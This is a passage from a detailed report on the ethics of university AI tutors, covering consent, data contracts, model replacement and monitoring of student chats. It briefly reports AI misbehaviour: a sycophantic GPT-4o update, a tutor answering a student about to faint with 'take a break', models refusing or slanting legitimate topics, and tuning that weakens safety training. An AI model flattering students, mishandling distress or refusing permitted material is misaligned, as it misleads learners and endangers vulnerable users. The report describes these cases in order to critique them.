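The Zurich survey also suggests that students may feel pressure to use a tutor even when it is optional. When Martínez Moreno and colleagues asked students whether they would feel compelled to adopt the AI Buddy if others were gaining an advantage from it, 58 per cent said yes and 24 per cent said no. This pressure can arise without any instructor applying it, and it would grow as tutors improved. It also makes it harder to defend giving students only the choice between accepting everything and going without the tutor, because a student who feels unable to do without the tutor will accept the logging and research as well.

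### Opt-out or opt-in

Amherst and Berkeley used a student's data only if the student had agreed (opt-in), while Monash used it unless the student objected (opt-out). Monash treated continued use of FLoRA as consent to the collection, study and publication of de-identified data.

The best argument for opt-out is that it produces more accurate research. Under opt-in, researchers lose students who never respond as well as those who refuse. At Amherst, 92 of 295 students did not take part. If overwhelmed or failing students are less likely to take part, a study could conclude that a tutor is harmless because the students it harmed are not in the data. Opt-out also means students don't have to say yes or no to an instructor. At Monash, students could use other tools for the assignment, and 65 chose not to use FLoRA.

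Supporters of opt-in can reply that researchers can often check for this bias. The Arizona team compared its participants with the whole class, and median completion of the challenges differed by at most 4.8 percentage points in any module. That is reassuring, but including the participants in the whole class makes the gap look smaller. The two groups may also have used the tutor differently despite similar completion rates.

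The argument for opt-in consent is that silence does not show agreement. A student who does nothing may agree, may not have read the email or may be afraid to object because the instructor has power over grades. Researchers cannot tell these students apart. If 57.1 per cent of Zurich students would give researchers access, a default that includes everyone will probably include many who would have refused if asked.

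Defenders of opt-out can answer that a click to opt in is also weak evidence of consent. People often accept terms they have not read, especially when they must accept them to reach an assignment. A student who must opt in to get the tutor at all has less freedom than one at Monash, who could opt out and use something else. The consequences of refusing may therefore matter more than the default.

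Whether consent should be opt-in or opt-out also depends on what students are asked to permit. Opt-out is easiest to defend when researchers at the same university study de-identified logs of ordinary coursework, and students get clear notice and can refuse without penalty. It is much harder to defend for training or publication, where mistakes are difficult to undo and the gain in accuracy does not justify releasing the data. Monash included publication in its opt-out, which seems too broad even with a generous right to withdraw. Randomly assigning students in a course to opt-in or opt-out could show how many students are missing from the data under each default, and whether they are the ones who struggle.

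### Hard cases

Students have little freedom to refuse an AI tutor when it is their main instructor. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Students Dropouts in an LLM-driven Interactive Online Course Using Language Models*, studied the AI course on MAIC, Tsinghua University's simulated classroom. They obtained informed consent and let participants withdraw at any time, but they mention no other way to take the course in their discussion of ethics. If there is none, students can refuse the tutor only by leaving the course, so they have no real choice when the course is required.

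A university in that position should offer a section with a human teacher. If it cannot, it should stop describing use of the tutor as consensual and defend it as a compulsory teaching method, like lectures, which students do not consent to either. Research on the logs can still be optional, and the MAIC study shows why it should be. Wang and colleagues used the logs to train a model to predict which students would drop out, then sent those students personalised emails that could mention a topic they had found confusing. Eight of the recipients logged in over the next three days. Some students would welcome such an email, but others would be disturbed to learn that a program had gone through their conversations to write it.

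Some first-year students are under 18. The Amherst study was limited to adults, and all the Monash participants were adults. The simplest solution is to give students under 18 the same tutor but leave them out of the research, but then researchers learn nothing about the youngest students.

In the Chinese survey, teachers passed on the invitations and pupils from grade 7 upwards gave their own consent on a screen. Letting pupils consent for themselves is easier to accept for an anonymous questionnaire than for a term of tutor logs. The age at which someone can consent to research varies by country, so a course team should check the local rules and not assume that every enrolled student is an adult. Before using a minor's data for publication or training, the team could also wait until the student turns 18 and ask again.

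Withdrawal is hardest once a model has been trained on a student's data. Deleting the student's records does not remove what the model learned from them. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without those records, which is realistic for a small project. The Berkeley team trained its models on 6,911 code submissions and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so it could discard those weights and train new ones. Nobody would retrain a large commercial model for one student, and retraining does not change copies that others have downloaded.

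The team cannot find a student's records to delete them if it has destroyed the link to the student's name. "You may withdraw at any time" is also misleading if a model already trained on those records stays unchanged after the student withdraws. An honest consent form would give the date training starts and explain what the team can still delete after that.

Individual consent works least well when a tutor affects the whole class. When Li and colleagues randomly assigned classes to receive AI tools, a student could decline to share exam scores but could not remove the tools from the class. At Maryland, grades were lower even among students who never opened the tutor, although the cause is uncertain. At Tufts, attendance at office hours fell sharply after the chatbot was introduced. If an instructor responded by holding fewer office hours, students who had refused the chatbot would lose help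 they relied on.

Giving every student a veto over an AI tutor would let one student decide for everyone else. Someone responsible for the course has to decide whether to use it, and should tell students about it before they enrol and keep office hours and other human help available.

Students can still have a say as a group. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) describes a class in which 44 students drew up a "Student Bill of AI Rights". It required the instructor to disclose where they had used AI, let students appeal any AI grade to a human, and solve every AI-generated problem before setting it. The exercise had offered all three as examples, so the list is weak evidence of what the students would have asked for unprompted. But the instructor agreed to be bound by it, which gave students some influence over decisions that none of them could opt out of alone. A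 majority cannot consent for the students it outvotes, so those students still need an alternative to the tutor.

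## Choosing and replacing the backend model

In a consent form, a course team can only promise students what the supplier of the backend model will do. If the form says that student messages will not be used for training, but the supplier trains on every message it receives, the promise is false even if the team made it in good faith. Choosing a model is therefore an ethical decision as well as a technical one, and a team that replaces the model has to check again that its promises are true.

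### What the choice decides

The choice of model determines which companies receive students' messages and in which country they process them. The country affects which authorities can demand access to the messages, and it can depend on a single setting. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, customers choose a "deployment" type when they set up a model. According to advice on Microsoft's help site, only the Standard type processes requests in the region the customer has chosen, while Global Standard and Data Zone Standard cannot guarantee processing within Switzerland. A Swiss university that had promised to keep messages in the country could break that promise by choosing the wrong type.

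The choice of model also determines how long the supplier keeps messages and whether it trains on them. The course's own software affects how much the supplier receives. *Awaking the Slides* (Zhang-Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the lecture software behind MAIC, which sends the model at most the last 12 messages of a class. SENSAI resends the whole conversation about a challenge with each request.

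Models also differ in what they refuse to discuss. A model that refuses all questions about breaking into computers would be useless in SENSAI's course. Models can also give slanted answers, which matter more in politics or history than in calculus, and students may not notice the slant. The system prompt can add restrictions. MAIC's prompt bars the AI teacher from giving opinions on sensitive topics and has it send students to a real teacher. That seems reasonable for contested questions, provided a real teacher is available.

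A weak model probably does most harm to weaker students. Students who are already lost are less likely than confident ones to notice a wrong step, or to recover from a muddled explanation by rephrasing the question or opening the textbook. A poor tutor also favours students who can pay for a better one privately. The trials at Maryland and the nineteen universities did not compare backend models, so course teams have to test this themselves. They could give each model the same problem in the words of a strong student, a struggling one and one writing in a second language, then have a teacher rate the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

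### How an ethics agreement narrows the options

A course's ethics agreement consists of the ethics approval, the consent form and the supplier's contract. The course can only use a model whose supplier can meet the agreement's terms, which must at least satisfy privacy law.

In the United States, FERPA generally forbids universities to disclose identifiable information from students' education records without written consent. Collecting a signature from every student would be impractical for most courses, but the law makes an exception for "school officials", and an outside company can count as one. The regulation, 34 CFR 99.31, sets three conditions:

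- The company performs a service for which the university would otherwise use its own employees.
- The university directly controls how the company uses and maintains the records.
- The company uses the information only for the purpose for which it received it, and does not pass it on without permission.

The university must also explain in its annual FERPA notice whom it counts as a school official.

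Tutoring easily meets the first condition. Direct control is hard to show with an ordinary online account, because the supplier writes the terms and can change them. Training a general-purpose model on identifiable conversations would probably breach the third condition, because it serves the supplier's business, not the course. The exception does not specify where data must be stored or when it must be deleted, so the contract must specify both. The exception also covers only services to the university, so a researcher who later wants to send identifiable logs to another company for a study needs a different legal basis, such as students' written consent.

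The University of Texas at Tyler's *AI Guidelines & Policies* bars staff from entering FERPA-protected records into ChatGPT because the university has no agreement with OpenAI. The university does have agreements covering Microsoft's Copilot and Azure OpenAI. Azure sells OpenAI's models, so a permitted tool and a forbidden one can run on the same model but be covered by different contracts. The guidelines also warn that clicking "I agree" forms a contract, and that a lecturer without authority to sign for the university may be personally responsible for complying with it.

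*Appendix 2* (2025), from UT Austin's Office of STEM Education Excellence, lists steps for instructors in a grant programme. They must turn off the ChatGPT setting that allows training on their data and, if students will use the tool, tell them how to do the same. Instructors also check whether the tool has TX-RAMP authorisation, a Texas security approval for cloud services. If it does not and the provider will not seek it, the instructor "assumes responsibility for any risks". This may protect the university, but it does little for students, because an instructor cannot audit a supplier or repair the damage from a data breach. Relying on each student to change a setting is also weaker than a contract that bars the provider from training on anyone's data.

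European law requires more of this to be in the contract. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the university is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, and the supplier is a "processor" acting on its behalf. Article 28 requires a binding contract between them, usually called a data processing agreement, that describes the data and the purpose and duration of its processing. The supplier must follow the university's documented instructions, keep the data secure, help students exercise their rights, and delete or return all the data when the service ends. It must also get the university's authorisation before using subcontractors.

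If the supplier used students' messages to improve its own products, it would become a controller for that use because it would be processing the data for its own purposes. The agreement does not cover that use. Even with the agreement, the university needs a legal basis for processing the data, and additional safeguards if the data leaves the European Economic Area for a country without equivalent protection.

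China also regulates the transfer of personal data abroad. *From 50% to Mastery in 3 Days* (2026), a paper on localising graduate-level AI tutors with few resources, cites the country's 2021 Personal Information Protection Law and two later sets of rules on these transfers. Depending on the data, an organisation may have to pass a government security assessment or sign a standard contract before sending it abroad.

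Such rules may have influenced the choice of model for MAIC. Yu and colleagues name both their ethics approval and their models but do not connect the two. Zhang-Li and colleagues say they used GLM-4, a Chinese model, in live classes because of "the ethical considerations of the partnering university and the existing collaboration agreement", but they do not explain those considerations. They used OpenAI's GPT-4V beforehand to prepare the lectures from the slides, so the American model processed teaching material and GLM-4 processed the messages of the 556 student volunteers. Other universities could divide the work in the same way if their agreements restrict student data but not slides.

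### Three ways to provide the model

The simplest way to provide a model is to send each request directly to a supplier through its application programming interface (API), a connection for software. SENSAI does this. The supplier maintains the model, and a course can start with little money. SENSAI cost about 1.1 cents per message. But the supplier receives every message and decides how long the model remains available.

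A course that has fine-tuned a supplier's model for its own teaching depends on the supplier even more. OpenAI says fine-tuned models shut down on the same schedule as their base models. After 6 January 2027, even existing customers of its self-serve fine-tuning will be unable to create new fine-tuned models.

A university gateway lets courses use several models through one campus system. *From Understanding to Creation* (Shehu, 2026) describes George Mason University's gateway, PatriotAI, as giving members of the university access to many models in a "protected, sandboxed setting". Shehu, the university's chief AI officer, used it to build a tutor for an AI course for students of all majors. In each conversation, the tutor explained one concept that students had already met in class, at increasing levels of difficulty, and then set multiple-choice questions. The tutor's instructions do not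 depend on any one model, so another instructor could reuse them elsewhere.

A gateway can apply the same login, logging and access rules to every course, and a team can change models without rebuilding its tutor. But if the gateway forwards a message to an outside supplier, that supplier's terms still apply. If a gateway is described as "protected", students need to know whether that means it removes their names, that suppliers have agreed to delete messages, or only that outsiders cannot log in. Easy switching is also a risk, because an instructor could send a class's messages to a new company by choosing another model from a menu. The gateway should offer each course only the models that the course's ethics agreement allows.

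The third way is to run a model on the university's own computers. PeteChat, Purdue's programming tutor, uses Llama-3. Meta has released that model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. Li, Tan and colleagues installed it on Gilbreth, a Purdue computing cluster. As reasons for doing so, they cite privacy and small studies at a distance-learning university in which students valued a university's own assistant over public tools.

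The Purdue team first trained the model on about 1,000 example questions and answers to teach it how Purdue teaches the subject. The examples drew on sources including syllabuses, lecture notes, old exams and course discussion boards. The team then trained the model on students' preferences using direct preference optimisation. This method uses pairs of replies to the same question, with one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better reply relative to the worse one, while keeping the model from changing too much.

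Li, Tan and colleagues report that tuning on preferences made PeteChat clearer and more concise in spring and summer 2025. However, they describe the same work as ongoing or planned in their discussion of limitations, so the improvement is not yet an established result. Tuning on students' preferences could also teach a tutor to do their homework, because students with a deadline may prefer replies that do it for them.

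Running the model on campus does not by itself keep all the data there. PeteChat's early prototype used OpenAI's moderation tools to filter messages, and only the later version has a local filter. The team also deployed the tutor through Gradio, a toolkit for building web interfaces, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. The article does not make clear whether student messages passed through Hugging Face's servers. Before a course promises that data will stay on campus, someone has to check what data leaves through the model, the filter, the search index and the error reports.

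*Tsinghua's student AI growth assistant 'Xiaoda'* describes a support chatbot that Tsinghua University introduced to all new undergraduates in 2024. The chatbot runs on a model developed at the university. The team decided to store all core data on campus, use anonymous data and sign agreements that rule out storing an individual's data or training on it. The article does not name the other parties to those agreements. Xiaoda also saves quiz results to a student's file, so the ban on storage presumably binds outside partners and not the university. Xiaoda can bring other AI agents into a chat, including one for psychology, and the promises would have to cover those agents too.

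These commitments concern Xiaoda, and the article does not extend them to MAIC. MAIC's lecture software ran on a cloud server and apparently called GLM-4 over a network. Tsinghua University says it fully developed GLM, but Zhipu AI, a company that grew out of the university, also develops and sells GLM models. Yu and colleagues list a second model family, MiniCPM, and two of them worked for ModelBest, which helped develop it. They also write that they collect interaction data and adapt the models through fine-tuning or prompts, but it is unclear whether they trained the models on students' messages. A student told only that MAIC uses "the university's own model" would not learn any of this.

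### Bans on Chinese models

Governments sometimes restrict which models a university can use. On 31 January 2025, Texas governor Greg Abbott banned the app of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, from state government devices, and public universities in Texas have to follow the state's rules on prohibited technology. Abbott cited the danger of Chinese apps harvesting data. A day earlier, Italy's data protection authority had ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data because it found the company's answers about what data it collected and where the data was stored completely insufficient.

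Both decisions concern data that reaches DeepSeek. The company also publishes the weights of its models, so a university can run one on its own computers without sending DeepSeek any data. This largely removes the privacy argument against using the model, and a ban on the app may not cover it. Some rules cover a company's products more broadly, so a course team should still check the wording of any ban that applies to it.

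A model keeps the slants it acquired in training even when a university runs it locally. DeepSeek's models have avoided questions about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square even when run on computers outside the company. This would be a serious fault in a tutor for modern Chinese history but would hardly matter in one for linear algebra. American models also refuse some legitimate questions, so it is better to test a model on the topics a course covers than to judge it by its country of origin. A blanket ban on Chinese models is easier to enforce, but several of the strongest models with published weights are Chinese, and a university that excludes them may have to choose between a weaker local tutor and an outside supplier.

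### Whether a campus-run model is more ethical

The argument that universities should run their own models holds only if doing so protects privacy, the models teach well enough, the university can maintain them, and their replies are at least as safe as those of models run by outside providers.

Privacy is the best reason to host the model locally. Local hosting keeps students' messages from an outside company, which is what most students in the Zurich survey would want. But it can also make the logs easier to access for people with power over the student. A supplier's employee has little reason to care what a student wrote about a lecturer, while the lecturer's colleague in the IT office may know them both. A supplier that deletes messages at once could protect students better than a campus server that keeps them for years. Local hosting improves privacy only if the university restricts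 who can read the logs and deletes them on time.

There is less evidence that campus-run models teach well enough. Li, Tan and colleagues judged that 64.1 per cent of PeteChat's 142 logged replies fitted its intended teaching style and 5.6 per cent went against it. Most of the rest were generic. Two replies contained outdated or incorrect course information. This was before the team added guardrails, and the course had no commercial model to compare it with. Llama-3 dates from 2024, and much better models with published weights are now available. A local model may well be good enough for a narrow subject with good course materials, but anyone planning to use one has to test this.

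The premise about safe replies is the weakest. Large suppliers have staff who work on responses to suicidal users and can update a model when they find a fault. Published models usually come with some safety training too, but Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that tuning can weaken it even when the training examples are harmless. A university that tunes a model on calculus questions should therefore repeat its tests of how the model responds to students in distress.

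In MAIC, a model that satisfied an ethics agreement still gave a doubtful reply. A student in a live class asked what to eat for lunch and then wrote that they were about to pass out. The AI teaching assistant told the student to take a break before continuing. Zhang-Li and colleagues treat both messages as attempts to distract the class, which they may have been. But if the student was about to faint, the reply should have told them to get help from someone nearby. A supplier's model could have made the same mistake, so this case is not evidence that local models are less safe.

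A university that hosts its own model needs the resources to maintain it. Purdue had a grant, a computing centre and people able to train a model, and its team planned to add training examples every semester. Someone also has to install security updates and provide enough capacity for the night before a deadline. SENSAI's annual bill would pay for very little of that staff time. But nobody can withdraw a model that the university has stored, so researchers can keep it unchanged throughout a study and run it again years later.

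The argument therefore holds for universities like Purdue, especially for courses where the tutor captures files or students tend to disclose private information, but not for every institution. A small college that relied on one volunteer to run its server would probably protect students better by signing a strict contract with a supplier and deleting data promptly.

### When GPT-4o disappeared

GPT-4o, the model behind SENSAI and the Maryland tutor, had no single retirement date. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but leave the API unchanged for the time being. It had withdrawn GPT-4o once before, when GPT-5 came out, and restored it after some paying users complained. After the February cut-off, ChatGPT conversations would default to GPT-5.2, according to ITPro. Tutors that reached GPT-4o through an API or Azure kept it for longer:

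| How the tutor reached GPT-4o | Notice | Shutdown | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 |
| OpenAI's API, "latest" version | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | GPT-5.1 (chat version) |
| Azure, standard deployments of the May and August 2024 versions | By 16 January 2026 | 31 March 2026 | GPT-5.1 |
| OpenAI's API, May 2024 version | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
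| OpenAI's API, August and November 2024 versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |

The August 2024 version thus lasts more than nine months longer through OpenAI than it did in standard deployments on Azure. Microsoft's own dates also varied, so a course team can rely only on the date for its own deployment. One Microsoft schedule gives 1 October 2026 for the May 2024 version. In its cloud for US government customers, Microsoft replaced that version with GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-5.1. Microsoft says course teams that had tuned GPT-4o on Azure can keep using their versions until 31 March 2027.

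OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before generally available models are retired, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. The last two versions of GPT-4o got three months, and OpenAI's list gives no reason. A 15-week semester is longer than three months, so a course could start before any notice is given and lose its model before the exam. Preview models are riskier because OpenAI may retire them with two weeks' notice, and Microsoft gives as little as 30 days' notice before replacing them. Universities could ask for contracts with a notice period longer than a semester. OpenAI also sells some customers dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date, but a single course probably couldn't afford it.

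### One replacement, step by step

Suppose a statistics course at an American university has 300 students and runs from mid-January to early May 2026. Its tutor uses the August 2024 version of GPT-4o in a standard Azure deployment. The ethics board has approved a study of the tutor, and the study is not exempt from the federal rules. The consent form says that messages go to "GPT-4o, hosted by Microsoft in the United States", and that nobody will use them to train a model.

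In January, the team in this example looks for the deadline. In *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, Mamidgi (2026) quotes the notice that Azure customers received. Microsoft would make GPT-5.1 the replacement on 9 March and shut GPT-4o down on 31 March. At some point in the weeks before the shutdown, it would upgrade deployments set to update automatically. Microsoft upgrades region by region, so a course with deployments in two regions could have students on different models on the same day. The team changes its setting so that no upgrade happens before the old version expires. It should check the setting itself because, according to a reply to Mamidgi's question, customers using Microsoft's Assistants service would have to move their tutors by hand.

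In early February, the team checks which promises still hold under GPT-5.1. The supplier and the contract stay the same, so the ban on training still applies if the contract covers the new model. The consent form will name the wrong model. The team also has to confirm that it can get GPT-5.1 in a deployment type that keeps processing in the United States, and that the retention terms are unchanged.

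In mid-February, the team sets up GPT-5.1 alongside GPT-4o and sends both the same requests, as OpenAI also advises. According to the reply to Mamidgi, GPT-5.1 follows system prompts more strictly, and its reasoning and response length differ somewhat. This strictness could strengthen a guardrail against giving away solutions, but it could also make the tutor reject a distressed student's message as off-topic.

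A small test can show a difference between models that is only due to chance. If GPT-4o gives away the solution to 6 of 100 homework requests and GPT-5.1 to 14 of 100, the difference is 8 percentage points. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of requests to each model. Here the standard error is about 4.2 points. The difference is just under twice that, so it could plausibly be due to chance. With 300 requests to each model and the same rates, the standard error falls to 2.4 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

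Rare failures are harder to rule out. Even if the new model responds well to all of 50 scripted disclosures of distress, it could still fail on up to about 6 per cent of such messages, because the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. The team should therefore read the replies closely as well as count failures, and test long conversations as well as single messages.

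**In late February**, the team should ask the ethics board for an amendment, which the study needs before the switch because the approved plan and the consent form both name GPT-4o. The team could switch before approval to remove an immediate hazard, but a supplier's retirement date is not one. If the board has not decided by 31 March, the team can stop collecting research data and keep the tutor running for teaching, if the people responsible for the course approve the new model. The study would then lose a few weeks of data.

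In early March, students get a short notice with the date of the change, the new model's name and any differences they are likely to see, such as shorter replies or firmer refusals to solve homework. It also repeats who receives their messages and how to leave the study. The tone of the replies may matter more than engineers expect, since some ChatGPT users asked for GPT-4o back because they liked its warmth.

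In mid-March, the team moves the whole class to the new model after one assignment is due and before the next begins, so that nobody has to get used to a different tutor on the night of a deadline. It records the exact time of the switch and keeps GPT-4o ready as a fallback until the 31st.

Comparing students' work before and after the switch would not isolate the effect of the switch, because the material also gets harder as the semester goes on. With the board's approval, the researchers could randomly give half the class GPT-5.1 for the last two weeks in which both models are available and compare the two groups' work. Assigning models this way would be fair only if testing had given no reason to think one model was worse for students.

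### Who approves which change

Not every replacement needs this much work. The table assumes a study that is not exempt from the US rules, and other countries' rules vary:

| Change | Promises affected | Tests to rerun | Ethics board | Who decides | What students are told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version, same supplier | Model name, expected behaviour | Teaching, guardrails, distress | Approval first if the plan or form names the model, or the risks change | Course lead, after testing | Date, new name, likely differences |
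| New supplier | Recipient, location, retention, training | All of these, plus data handling | Approval first, usually with new consent | Privacy and contracts staff with the course lead | Who now gets their messages, how to refuse |
| Same model, new region | Location | A short check that replies are unchanged | Approval first if the plan or form gives the location | Privacy staff | The new location |
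| Move to a campus server | Recipient, staff access to logs | All tests, plus heavy use | Approval first | IT office with the course lead | Which staff can read the logs |
| Tuning on student messages | Training | All tests, plus a search for personal details in replies | Approval first, with separate consent | Privacy staff, never the course team alone | What the training uses, how to refuse |
| Switching off a dangerous model | Access to the tutor | Distress and basic accuracy, before any return | Report promptly afterward | Any member of staff on call | That the tutor is off, where to get help |

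An exempt study usually needs no amendment for a new model version, but the team should ask the board about any change that could affect the exemption. Under the GDPR, a new version from the same supplier may not require notice, because the data processing agreement covers companies, not individual models. But adding another company's model to a gateway may introduce a new subcontractor that the university has to authorise.

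### Updates without an announcement

A supplier can also change a model without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model so flattering that the company withdrew the update within days. A tutor with the same fault might agree with students' mistakes for a week before staff noticed. APIs often offer both a dated version, such as the August 2024 GPT-4o, and a name that always points to the latest version. A course should use the dated version. Finished products, such as the Copilot used at Bangalore, may not offer that choice.

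Universities can make unannounced changes too. PeteChat's design lets course staff upload a document and have the tutor draw on it within minutes. This is useful for a new deadline, but staff could also upload an answer key. An edit to the system prompt or another round of tuning can alter replies as much as a new model does, so it should get the same tests.

To catch unannounced changes, a team can send the tutor the same few dozen questions every week and have someone read any replies that differ noticeably from earlier ones. Each question needs several tries because replies vary even when the tutor hasn't changed. The log should record the model version, system prompt and date with every reply. Otherwise, staff investigating a complaint in May might be unable to tell which version of the tutor the student was using in March.

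The team should keep its prompts and test questions in its own files. On 30 November 2026, near the end of the autumn semester, OpenAI was scheduled to shut down its tools for storing prompts and running evaluations. A team that kept its only copies there risked losing its tests just before it had to replace GPT-4o.

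## Monitoring student conversations

Weekly test questions can show that a tutor has changed, but only real conversations show what students ask and how the tutor answers. Monitoring means that people or software inspect those conversations, either as they happen or afterwards. It differs from logging because a university can store every message without inspecting any, or use a filter that checks messages without storing them. A student who has agreed to logging has therefore not agreed to let any particular person or program read the conversations.

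### Who needs to see what

Universities have five main reasons to monitor a tutor. None of them requires staff to have every student's full conversations with names attached. A defensible division, though no law sets it out in this form, would be:

| Purpose | Data needed | Who should see it | Form | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the tutor's replies | A sample of questions and replies, plus any that students report | Course team | Without names | Until the team has fixed and retested the fault |
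| Protecting a student at risk | The worrying message, what came just before it, and who wrote it | Trained support staff, not the person who grades the student | With the name | A few days for false alarms; real cases as long as counselling records |
| Improving teaching | Common topics, errors and unanswered questions | Instructor | Class totals | Until the next revision of the course |
| Research | Logs of consenting students, sometimes with marks | Approved research team | Codes in place of names | As the consent form states |
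| Policing misconduct | Exchanges about the disputed work | The student and whoever handles the case | Complete, with times | Until the case and any appeal end |

Many teachers do not want to read every student conversation. One teacher in *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers set up classroom chatbots, preferred having urgent conversations flagged to checking every one. Another warned that parents might not want teachers "watching what my kid's doing at all times".

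Products differ widely in what they let instructors see. Nectir, a company that sells course assistants, says on its page *Watching Students Think* that instructors see general themes but no individual chat logs. Teachers using the statistics tool described in *LLteacher* (2025) grade homework by reading the student's whole conversation with the model.

### How one purpose turns into another

LLteacher uses the same conversation log for help, grading and accountability. This is fair if students know that the conversation is the assignment. But it also means that the person grading a student can read any very basic questions the student needs to ask.

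More often, researchers reuse data gathered for another purpose because it already exists and is easy to reuse. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DeanLLM*, retrieved 45,126 assignments that students had submitted at Monash University in the first semester of 2021 to test AI feedback. They had ethics approval and released only synthetic imitations of the work. But the students had submitted their assignments for a grade, well over a year before the release of ChatGPT, and could hardly have expected this use.

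A label created for research can look like an accusation when an instructor sees it beside a student's name. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) analyses logs, with identities removed, from 11,406 students in 200 classes. It labels 10.4 per cent of sessions as "shallow engagement", in which copying and pasting was common. The label is harmless in a comparison of classes, but an instructor could take it as evidence that a particular student cheated, although many students paste in only an error message.

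Monitoring can drift from its original purpose by accident. Anyone who reads enough conversations to check the tutor's accuracy will eventually find a student who is in danger or seems to have cheated. The course team should decide before term how to respond. One workable rule is that reviewers report any threat to life to support staff, whatever their reason for reading, but don't report apparent cheating they find during a quality check. Some cheating would go unpunished, but without this rule every quality check would also be a search for misconduct.

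### Summaries in place of transcripts

Several courses have tried to inform the instructor about students' conversations without showing anyone the transcripts. In the Bangalore course, Simmhan and Kulkarni had GPT-4o mini rate the students' transcripts for depth, with 0 for a brief mention, 1 for a basic question, 2 for follow-up questions or comparisons, and 3 for close examination through reasoning. No person reviewed the scores, and the article reports no comparison with human raters.

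The rise in median depth between the two weeks that Simmhan and Kulkarni compared is therefore hard to interpret. The weeks covered different topics, and students may have found cloud services easier to discuss than virtualisation. Median message length also rose, from 48.2 to 54.4 words, which they take as a sign of more reflective conversation. But pasted text also lengthens messages, and students who received their scores by email may have learned to write messages that score well. An unchecked score does little harm as private feedback, but it would be a poor basis for a grade or a warning.

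*ITAS* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) describes a tutor for a graduate course in quantum computing at Old Dominion University in Virginia. The paper uses the term "Blind Instructor Problem" because the tutor collects more information about students than the instructor can get through normal channels. The system replaces names with codes as it stores each event. When the instructor asks about a lesson, a fixed program fetches the chat messages (cut to 300 characters), video activity, code errors and exercise results, and a language model answers from these alone. The model cannot run its own searches or look up who a code belongs to, however the question is worded.

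The system helped the instructor improve the course. When asked about one module, it reported that several students had stopped watching the lecture at around minute 42. The module's four exercises all covered operations on a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, but the lecture moved on to several qubits at minute 44. The instructor added exercises on the later material. This finding came from video activity and the list of exercises, so it did not require reading anyone's private questions.

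*From Prototype to Classroom* (2026), a companion article, overstates students' anonymity when it describes the system's findings as untraceable to any single student. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides acknowledge that the model reads a separate stream of events for each student and that an instructor could follow one code from video to chat to exercise. Because the class had only five students, an instructor who hears that someone used the wrong variable name in an exercise could probably work out who it was.

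At Kyushu University in Japan, Ma, Ren and colleagues built a screen that shows instructors a summary of each student's session with the AI instead of the transcript (*Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*, 2026). A second model classifies the student's prompts, describes the main difficulty and lists risks, such as relying on direct answers. The researchers loaded it with 230 sessions from a class of 22 and showed it to six instructors and eight students.

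All six instructors rated the summaries 4 out of 5 for trustworthiness, but they could not see the conversations, so their ratings are not evidence that the summaries were accurate. Some asked to be able to inspect the details for students at risk. In the school pilot described in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025), teachers also had the full logs and rated more than 140 summaries on points such as accuracy and relevance. A university should run a similar check on a small sample of conversations, with the students' consent, before anyone relies on the summaries.

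The Kyushu students were comfortable sharing which concepts they had asked about, but less willing to share their exact words. One wanted to keep wrong hypotheses private. Another did not want the instructor to know how many questions they had asked, in case it seemed too many. The screen lists each student by name with their number of sessions and the number of messages in each, so it would reveal roughly what this student wanted to hide, even if it left out the transcripts.

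One professor in the trial at 19 universities used a simpler method, in which students submitted their own conversations after cutting any parts they wanted to. The professor read them to see "where people are getting tripped up", as quoted by Li and colleagues. Students may remove the parts that best show what confused them, and the method is useless for finding someone in danger. It is probably good enough for improving next week's lecture, and it lets students control what the instructor sees.

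### Predicting who will drop out

The team behind MAIC, Tsinghua University's simulated classroom, used its logs to find students who were about to drop out. Of the 186 students Wang and colleagues analysed in the course on AI, 76 (40.9 per cent) did not complete all six chapters. A student's college, gender and self-rated motivation had little or no relation to how far they got. Students who wrote to the AI agents more often and at greater length tended to get further.

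The researchers turned these records into 1,201 prediction cases. Each gave a model a student's conversations up to the start of one chapter and asked whether the student would drop out by the end of that chapter or a later one. They kept a fifth of the cases for testing:

| Predictor | Accuracy | Share of dropouts found | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 71.6% | 25.0% | 90.9% |
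| GPT-4, a few examples | 77.9% | 45.0% | 92.1% |
| Smaller model trained on the course's own records | 95.4% | 90.6% | 96.6% |

Accuracy alone makes GPT-4 look better than it was. Judging by the figures, about 37 per cent of the test cases were dropouts, so a program that always predicted "will stay" would have been right about 63 per cent of the time without identifying a single dropout. The trained model did far better, but its training data came from a single course. Each student also supplied six or seven cases on average. If cases from the same student were in both the training and the test data, the model may have done well partly by recognising students it had already seen.

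The next term, the course had 14 logins in the three days before the team emailed at-risk students and 25 in the three days after. Of the 17 students who logged in after the emails, eight had received one. Those eight had been away for 52.6 days on average, so the emails probably brought some of them back. Wang and colleagues call the increase a direct result of their intervention, but they had no comparison group, and students who log in may still not finish the course. To measure the effect, they would need to withhold the emails from a randomly chosen group of at-risk students.

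Having software read the conversations was also probably unnecessary. A list of everyone who had not logged in for a month would probably have included most of those eight students. Before analysing what students write, a university should test whether login dates and message counts predict dropout nearly as well.

### Checking the tutor's replies

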